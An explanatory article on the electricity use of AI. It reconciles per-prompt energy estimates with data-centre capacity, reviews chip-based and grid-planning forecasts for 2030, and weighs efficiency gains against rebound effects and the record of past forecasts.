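At 0.34 Wh each, the 2.5 billion prompts a day that ChatGPT received in July 2025 used about 850 megawatt-hours a day, or 35 megawatts (MW) on average. A single data centre of ordinary size could handle that load. AI as a whole used tens of gigawatts (GW) by mid-2026, according to Ostrovsky, who compares that amount to New York State's peak demand. Business Today (2026), citing a Stanford report, put AI data centres at 29.6 GW in late 2025, more than 800 times the figure for ChatGPT's prompts. Anyone who forecasts electricity demand from chatbot traffic has to explain that difference.

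### Where the rest of the power goes

Part of the gap comes from comparing average use with capacity. The 35 MW is an average, while the 29.6 GW is what AI data centres would need if all their chips ran at full power. Epoch AI estimates such totals by adding up the power of the AI chips sold by the five largest makers, then multiplying by 2.5 to cover networking, cooling and the rest of the building. The Stanford figure probably comes from the same calculation, since it includes 11.8 GW for the chips, and 11.8 × 2.5 is 29.5.

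Actual use is lower because capacity grew during the year, some of the chips sold were not yet running, and running chips rarely draw full power. Ritchie, using IEA data, puts the electricity use of AI-focused data centres at 155 TWh in 2025. That is an average of 17.7 GW, still about 500 times 35 MW.

OpenAI has disclosed enough about its data centres to break the gap into steps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the company's year-end capacity at 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. It also estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between running models and developing them. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate during 2025, it was about 1.07 GW in the middle of the year.

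| Step | Power | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's prompts at 0.34 Wh, July 2025 (average) | 35 MW | |
| The same prompts at 0.73 Wh, the mean for a whole fleet (average) | 76 MW | 2.1 times |
| OpenAI's capacity for running models, mid-2025 | about 530 MW | 7 times |
| All of OpenAI's capacity, mid-2025 | about 1,070 MW | 2 times |
| All of OpenAI's capacity, end of 2025 | 1,900 MW | 1.8 times |
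| All AI capacity worldwide, end of 2025 | 29,600 MW | 16 times |

The largest step is from OpenAI to everyone else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share of the power capacity in the table is only 6%, partly because the world total includes older, less efficient chips and some not yet installed. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI division) together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by Epoch AI's median estimates, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide.

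More than half of AI computing happens outside the labs that make the best-known chatbots. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which includes businesses using Gemini. In mid-2025, Meta used about half of its AI chips for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Someone scrolling through Instagram therefore causes a lot of AI computing without writing a prompt. Ritchie thinks such diffuse use, along with AI summaries, translation and content moderation, is the most plausible explanation for most of the missing electricity.

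The sevenfold step within OpenAI is harder to break down. It includes long reasoning, coding agents, images and API use by businesses. The IEA's report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* suggests that a high-resolution image may take ten times the energy of a short text answer. At 3 Wh each, the 1.5 billion images ChatGPT now makes each week would draw an average of 27 MW, nearly as much as all the text prompts of July 2025. Nobody has published comparable figures for video.

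The step also includes capacity that sits idle. Lawrence Berkeley, a US government laboratory, estimates that servers answering users' requests do only about a fifth of the work they could do over a year, because companies need enough of them for the busiest hours. Such servers might draw a third of their full power on average, so OpenAI's 530 MW of capacity would draw about 175 MW, and ordinary prompts would account for over 40% of that draw. But AI chips have been scarce, so OpenAI probably kept its chips much busier than that.

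Including model development doubles OpenAI's total. Ritchie doubts that training explains much of the gap, because even some of the largest models reportedly took less than 1 TWh to train. xAI's Grok 4 took 0.31 TWh. But that figure covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, generating training data and other research. If half of OpenAI's mid-2025 capacity had run at full power for a year, it would have used 4.7 TWh, more than the IEA's estimate for answering every web search with AI.

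Similarly, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on running its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Training probably takes a smaller share across the industry, since most companies mainly run models that already exist.

Growth accounts for the remaining step, from mid-2025 to the end of the year. If AI capacity kept doubling annually, it reached about 42 GW by mid-2026, which widens the gap further. These steps show where the power could have gone, but only the companies know the actual amounts. The IEA notes that no company that published a per-prompt figure has said how it will divide its planned capacity among training, video, agents and other uses.

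### Forecasting from chips

Most serious forecasts start from equipment. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the Lawrence Berkeley study, work in four stages:

1. Add up the servers that manufacturers have shipped and expect to ship, using data from market-research firms.
2. Subtract the ones that owners have retired. The main estimate assumes that an AI server lasts five years.
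3. Multiply the remaining servers by their average power and by the 8,760 hours in a year.
4. Multiply by the PUE to add cooling and other overheads.

The average power in the third stage depends on how busy the servers are:

average power = power when working × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the computing a server does in a year as a share of the most it could do. Smith and colleagues assume 80% for training and, by 2030, 20% for answering requests. They put idle power at 20% of the maximum, so a server with a maximum of 10 kW would draw 2 kW when idle. If it draws 8 kW when working, it would average 3.2 kW for answering requests and 6.8 kW for training. With a PUE of 1.14, a million such servers would use 32 TWh a year to answer requests and more than twice as much for training.

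With these numbers, electricity use depends more on how many servers are switched on than on how many prompts they answer. If traffic rises by half, utilisation goes from 20% to 30% and average power per server from 3.2 to 3.8 kW, an increase of only 19%. Servers that are on but receive no prompts still draw 2 kW each, 63% of what they draw at 20% utilisation. Multiplying the extra prompts by the average energy per prompt would overstate the immediate rise in electricity use, though a company whose traffic keeps growing will eventually buy more servers.

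The weak point is utilisation, which outsiders can't measure. In their 2024 report, the Berkeley researchers assumed 40% utilisation for answering requests. They lowered it after industry experts said it was too high, but they still have no reliable data. Raising both utilisation and idle power to 30% adds 133 TWh to their estimate for the United States in 2030, more than any other single change they tested.

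Shipment forecasts are uncertain too. The number of AI chips expected to ship in 2030 fell by as much as half between the data sets Smith and colleagues bought for their first report and those they bought for their second. Expected revenue rose, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. Analysts can use orders to forecast reasonably well for the next six months to two years, but beyond that they are mostly extrapolating.

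Even so, chips have been a much better guide to demand than queries. In February 2023, SemiAnalysis's model implied that ChatGPT used 564 megawatt-hours a day, an average of 23.5 MW. By July 2025, published figures implied 35 MW, only 50% more. The number of prompts had grown about thirteenfold, but the estimated energy per prompt had fallen more than eightfold, partly because the old estimate was too high. OpenAI's capacity grew about fivefold between the end of 2023 and mid-2025 alone, and an estimate based only on prompts and energy per prompt would have missed nearly all of that growth.

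Forecasters can still use query counts to check whether demand is keeping up with the servers that companies have already ordered. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens people process is growing about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips could generate with a fixed model is growing 3.4-fold a year. If both estimates are right, companies will have little trouble keeping their new servers busy, unless they move customers to smaller models.

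### De Vries's forecast for 2027

De Vries made an early chip-based forecast in the same 2023 article as his estimates for AI search. He called it "more pragmatic" than the search scenario. Analysts expected that Nvidia could ship 1.5 million AI servers in 2027, and de Vries multiplied that by the full power of two existing models:

1.5 million × 6.5 kW = 9.75 GW, or 85.4 TWh a year

1.5 million × 10.2 kW = 15.3 GW, or 134 TWh a year

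These totals cover one year's shipments from one company. They leave out cooling, servers bought in earlier years and other manufacturers' chips. But they may overstate the electricity used by the servers they do count, because they assume that every server runs at full power all year, which de Vries said was unlikely.

AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, already more than the top of his range of 85 to 134 TWh for 2027. The 155 TWh includes everything he left out, so it doesn't show that he was wrong, only that his range would have been a bad estimate of AI's total electricity use in 2027.

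It is fairer to compare his estimate with chip shipments. His 1.5 million servers would contain 12 million chips. According to the data that Smith and colleagues use, manufacturers shipped just over 7 million AI chips in 2024 and will ship 19 million in 2030. At a steady growth rate, shipments would reach about 11.5 million in 2027. That count covers graphics chips sent to the United States and other companies' custom chips worldwide, so the global number will be higher, but his estimate was at least close.

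De Vries underestimated the power each chip would need. His two server models draw 0.8 and 1.3 kW per chip, whereas a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws 130 kW, or 1.8 kW per chip. Twelve million Blackwell chips would draw about 22 GW and use 190 TWh a year at full power. The IEA reports that the supply of memory for AI chips limits production to around 25 GW of servers a year until 2027, so 22 GW is plausible. De Vries's estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.2, which is a good result for a four-year forecast in this field.

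### Why grid planners need more than annual energy

Annual energy totals are useful for estimating fuel use and emissions. Grid planners also need to know the highest load at each place and when it will occur, because the local lines and transformers have to carry it. Prompt counts don't show the size or timing of these local peaks. A prompt from London may run on a server in Virginia, and a company can train a model wherever it finds power.

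Location matters because data centres cluster. They used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 but as much as 20% to 30% in some states and metropolitan areas, according to the IEA. EPRI projects that they will use 39% to 57% of Virginia's electricity by 2030. The IEA also studied 21 large AI data centres in the United States, with planned capacities of 0.6 to 5 GW each, and found that 19 were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. A 1 GW site at full power uses as much energy in a day as 70 billion prompts at 0.34 Wh each.

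Converting annual energy use into grid-connection capacity adds another large uncertainty. Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, an average of 74 GW. They assume that data centres use about half of their connection capacity on average, because operators want backup and room for maintenance, so the data centres would need 148 GW of connections. In their scenario with busier servers, electricity use rises by a fifth but the required connection capacity doesn't change, because the equipment is the same.

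The timing of data centres' electricity use can matter more than the total. If American data centres partly shut down at the busiest times, the grid could gain 76 GW of spare capacity, according to Ostrovsky. This would cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, or about 22 hours of normal use spread over the year. The average energy per prompt would barely change, but a utility could avoid building power plants that run for only a few days a year.

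Planners usually begin with requests to connect to the grid, which exaggerate demand. In Texas, requests from large users grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, and most came from data centres. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Developers will never build many of the proposed projects, and EPRI advises against reading announced capacity as a forecast of the near-term peak.

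Waiting for better information is also risky. The IEA puts delivery times at two to three years for transformers and around five years for gas turbines, while a new grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. A utility may have to order equipment before it knows whether a data centre will open. In Alberta, where connection requests exceeded the province's peak demand, the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 GW.

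### Current projections

Projections for 2030 vary with what they include and the forecasting method used. One of the highest is from the research organisation RAND, which estimates that AI data centres could need 68 GW worldwide by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030 if the supply of chips keeps growing exponentially (cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The table compares this estimate with the other main projections.

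| Projection | What it covers | Result for 2030 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2026 | All data centres, world | 950 TWh, up from 485 TWh in 2025 | Server shipments |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | All data centres, US | 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity (range 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3%) | Shipments of servers and AI chips |
| EPRI, 2026 | All data centres, US | 380 to 790 TWh, or 9% to 17% | Projects operating, under construction and planned in each state |
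| EPRI, 2024 | All data centres, US | 4.6% to 9.1% | Assumed growth of 3.7% to 15% a year |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | AI data centres, US | 100 GW | Extrapolation of current growth |
| RAND, in ITU's report | AI data centres, world | Up to 327 GW | Exponential growth in chip supply |

EPRI's new range is about 60% higher than its old one, which assumed growth of at most 15% a year. Smith and colleagues estimate that electricity use by American data centres grew 22% in 2025 and will grow 29% in 2026. EPRI now looks at individual projects and varies how many of them developers complete. Its figures include cryptocurrency mining, which the Berkeley study leaves out.

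The IEA's four scenarios for 2030 all fall within about 100 TWh of its central figure, according to Ritchie. She explains that much of the growth is already determined, since data centres take years to build and shortages of chips and power limit how fast companies can add more. The scenarios diverge widely only after 2030.

That narrow range probably understates the uncertainty. Smith and colleagues report that the IEA projected in 2025 that American data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Their own projection is 50% higher, though both use server shipments. The two current projections are also hard to reconcile. If American data centres used 649 TWh and the world's used 950 TWh, the American share would be 68%, whereas the IEA says the United States has about half of current capacity and of announced additions.

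Ostrovsky's 100 GW is a conditional extrapolation, and he doesn't say whether it is capacity or average use. Drawing 100 GW all year would use 876 TWh, more than the top of the Berkeley range for all data centres combined. The Berkeley estimate for AI servers and their cooling works out at about 46 GW on average. The two figures are compatible if 100 GW is capacity and data centres use about half of it. Modern Power Systems reported an earlier projection that American AI capacity would grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, so extrapolations have also risen quickly.

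None of the projections in the table depends on the energy of a search or a chatbot answer, so they would all stay the same if Google revised its figure for a search from 0.3 Wh to 0.03 Wh.

### Efficiency against growth

The IEA says that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Ostrovsky says that the power AI data centres need has roughly doubled every year. If both are right, the amount of work must be growing twentyfold:

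growth in work = growth in energy × gain in efficiency = 2 × 10 = 20

Other evidence suggests less than twentyfold growth, though twentyfold is possible. The IEA cites research showing that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. It also reports that leading chips do 30% to 40% more computing per watt each year. Together these gains come to a little under fourfold. Better software for running models would have to provide the rest of the gain needed for twentyfold growth, and the best-known example, Google's 33-fold reduction in a year, may partly reflect a shift between models. The IEA also estimates that the electricity used by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, less than a doubling. With a fourfold gain in efficiency, that implies sixfold growth in work.

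Either way, "work" here means the kind of tasks people did a year earlier. The tenfold gain means that the same result takes a tenth of the energy, but people tend to ask for more once a model can do more. The IEA estimates that the chips alone use anywhere from 0.05 Wh for a text answer from a medium-sized model to 50 Wh for an agent that uses a reasoning model, a thousandfold difference.

For example, someone might ask a chatbot ten questions a day at 0.3 Wh each, for a total of 3 Wh. A year later each answer takes 0.03 Wh, but the person also gives an agent one job a day, which uses 15 Wh. Requests have risen by 10%, while daily energy use has risen about fivefold, to 15.3 Wh. A forecaster who expected the efficiency gain but not the agent would have predicted a 90% fall in energy use.

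Falling energy use per prompt is a poor reason to expect data-centre demand to fall. It is also a poor reason to expect demand to rise, unless cheaper answers lead people to use more AI.

### The evidence for a rebound

A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it, cancelling some or all of the saving. When the extra use outweighs the saving, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. De Vries suggested in 2023 that the sudden interest in generative AI could be such an effect. The IEA says efficiency is encouraging wider adoption. Neither estimates how much of the growth is due to lower costs.

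AI answers in Google Search are a likely example of efficiency increasing demand. Google gave them to billions of users as their cost fell sharply, and it probably would not have done so at 2023 prices. Efficiency can also lead to larger models. When a lab can train last year's model with a fraction of the energy, it usually uses the saving to train a better one. Ostrovsky writes that the added capability has attracted more customers.

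However, much of the growth would probably have happened without lower costs. More than 90% of Americans who use AI use free chatbots, so a fall in the cost of an answer doesn't change what they pay, although it may let companies offer them more. Businesses have been buying more even as computing has become more expensive. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, with especially strong demand for coding and agents. The cost of a completed task may still have fallen, but the more obvious explanation is that the models had become good enough to do jobs customers wanted done.

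The shortage of chips also makes a rebound hard to measure. While customers are waiting for capacity, a company that halves the energy of each answer will serve twice as many requests, and its electricity use will stay about the same. In the data, this looks like a rebound that cancels the entire saving. Once supply caught up with demand, this effect would end, and further efficiency gains could then reduce electricity use.

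EPRI found that US data centres' electricity use was flat from 2010 to 2017 even though demand for computing kept growing. Efficiency improved, and companies moved their work from small, wasteful server rooms to large cloud data centres. People used much more computing as it became cheaper, but not enough to outweigh the savings. A rebound in AI use is therefore likely, but there is no good evidence that it must exceed the savings every year.

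### The record of past forecasts

Several well-known forecasts of computing's electricity use have been far too high. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the digital economy could take half of American electricity within a decade. Jonathan Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues checked the figures and found that Huber and Mills had overestimated the internet's electricity use about eightfold. Smith and colleagues estimate that even in 2024, data centres used only 4.7% of American electricity.

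In 2015, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected that data centres, networks and personal devices would together use roughly 8,000 TWh worldwide in 2030. Data centres accounted for about 3,000 TWh of that expected case, and for nearly 8,000 TWh on their own in the worst case. The IEA now projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030.

Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues explained in *Science* in 2020 why such projections had failed. Between 2010 and 2018, computing in data centres grew more than sixfold, but their electricity use rose by only about 6%, to 205 TWh. Forecasters had projected growth in internet traffic and assumed that efficiency would improve much more slowly than it did. Estimates that multiply future chatbot traffic by today's energy per prompt can overestimate demand for the same reason.

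One reading of this history is that today's forecasts will also prove too high. Energy per AI task is falling much faster than energy per unit of computing did in the 2010s. Developers are again asking for far more power than they will use, as the Texas requests show. Investors may also lose patience. The IEA reports that stock-market investors became more cautious about AI in late 2025, and that China cancelled a large number of data-centre projects after senior officials warned of overinvestment. If the low server utilisation rates given by Smith and colleagues are correct, existing servers could take on much more work before companies needed new ones.

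The other reading is that this build-out is different because companies are already paying for the chips and sites. The IEA expected the largest technology companies' capital spending to rise by 75% in 2026. The world's data centres already used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Some of the savings that kept demand flat in the 2010s are also no longer available. Companies can move out of an inefficient server room only once, and removing all the overhead from an AI data centre with a PUE of 1.14 would cut its electricity use by only 12%.

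Recent forecasts have more often been too low than too high. EPRI has raised its range, de Vries underestimated the power of future chips, and RAND's figure of 21 GW for AI in 2025 was below the 29.6 GW that Business Today later reported. Smith and colleagues, however, slightly lowered their estimates for 2023 and 2024, mainly because manufacturers had shipped fewer chips than the earlier data showed.

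For the next two years or so, the second reading is stronger. Companies have ordered the chips, and many of the sites are under construction. A company that has spent billions on a data centre will try hard to keep it busy. But many sites are still far from finished. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW running in April 2026, out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

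Existing orders provide much less support for the high projections for 2030. The IEA's central projection alone requires $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. Some of that money will only replace today's AI servers, which will begin to wear out by then. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading labs come to use most of the world's AI computing, they can keep quadrupling their own each year only if the industry more than doubles its annual spending every year. That spending may be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and Epoch AI considers such growth from there feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.
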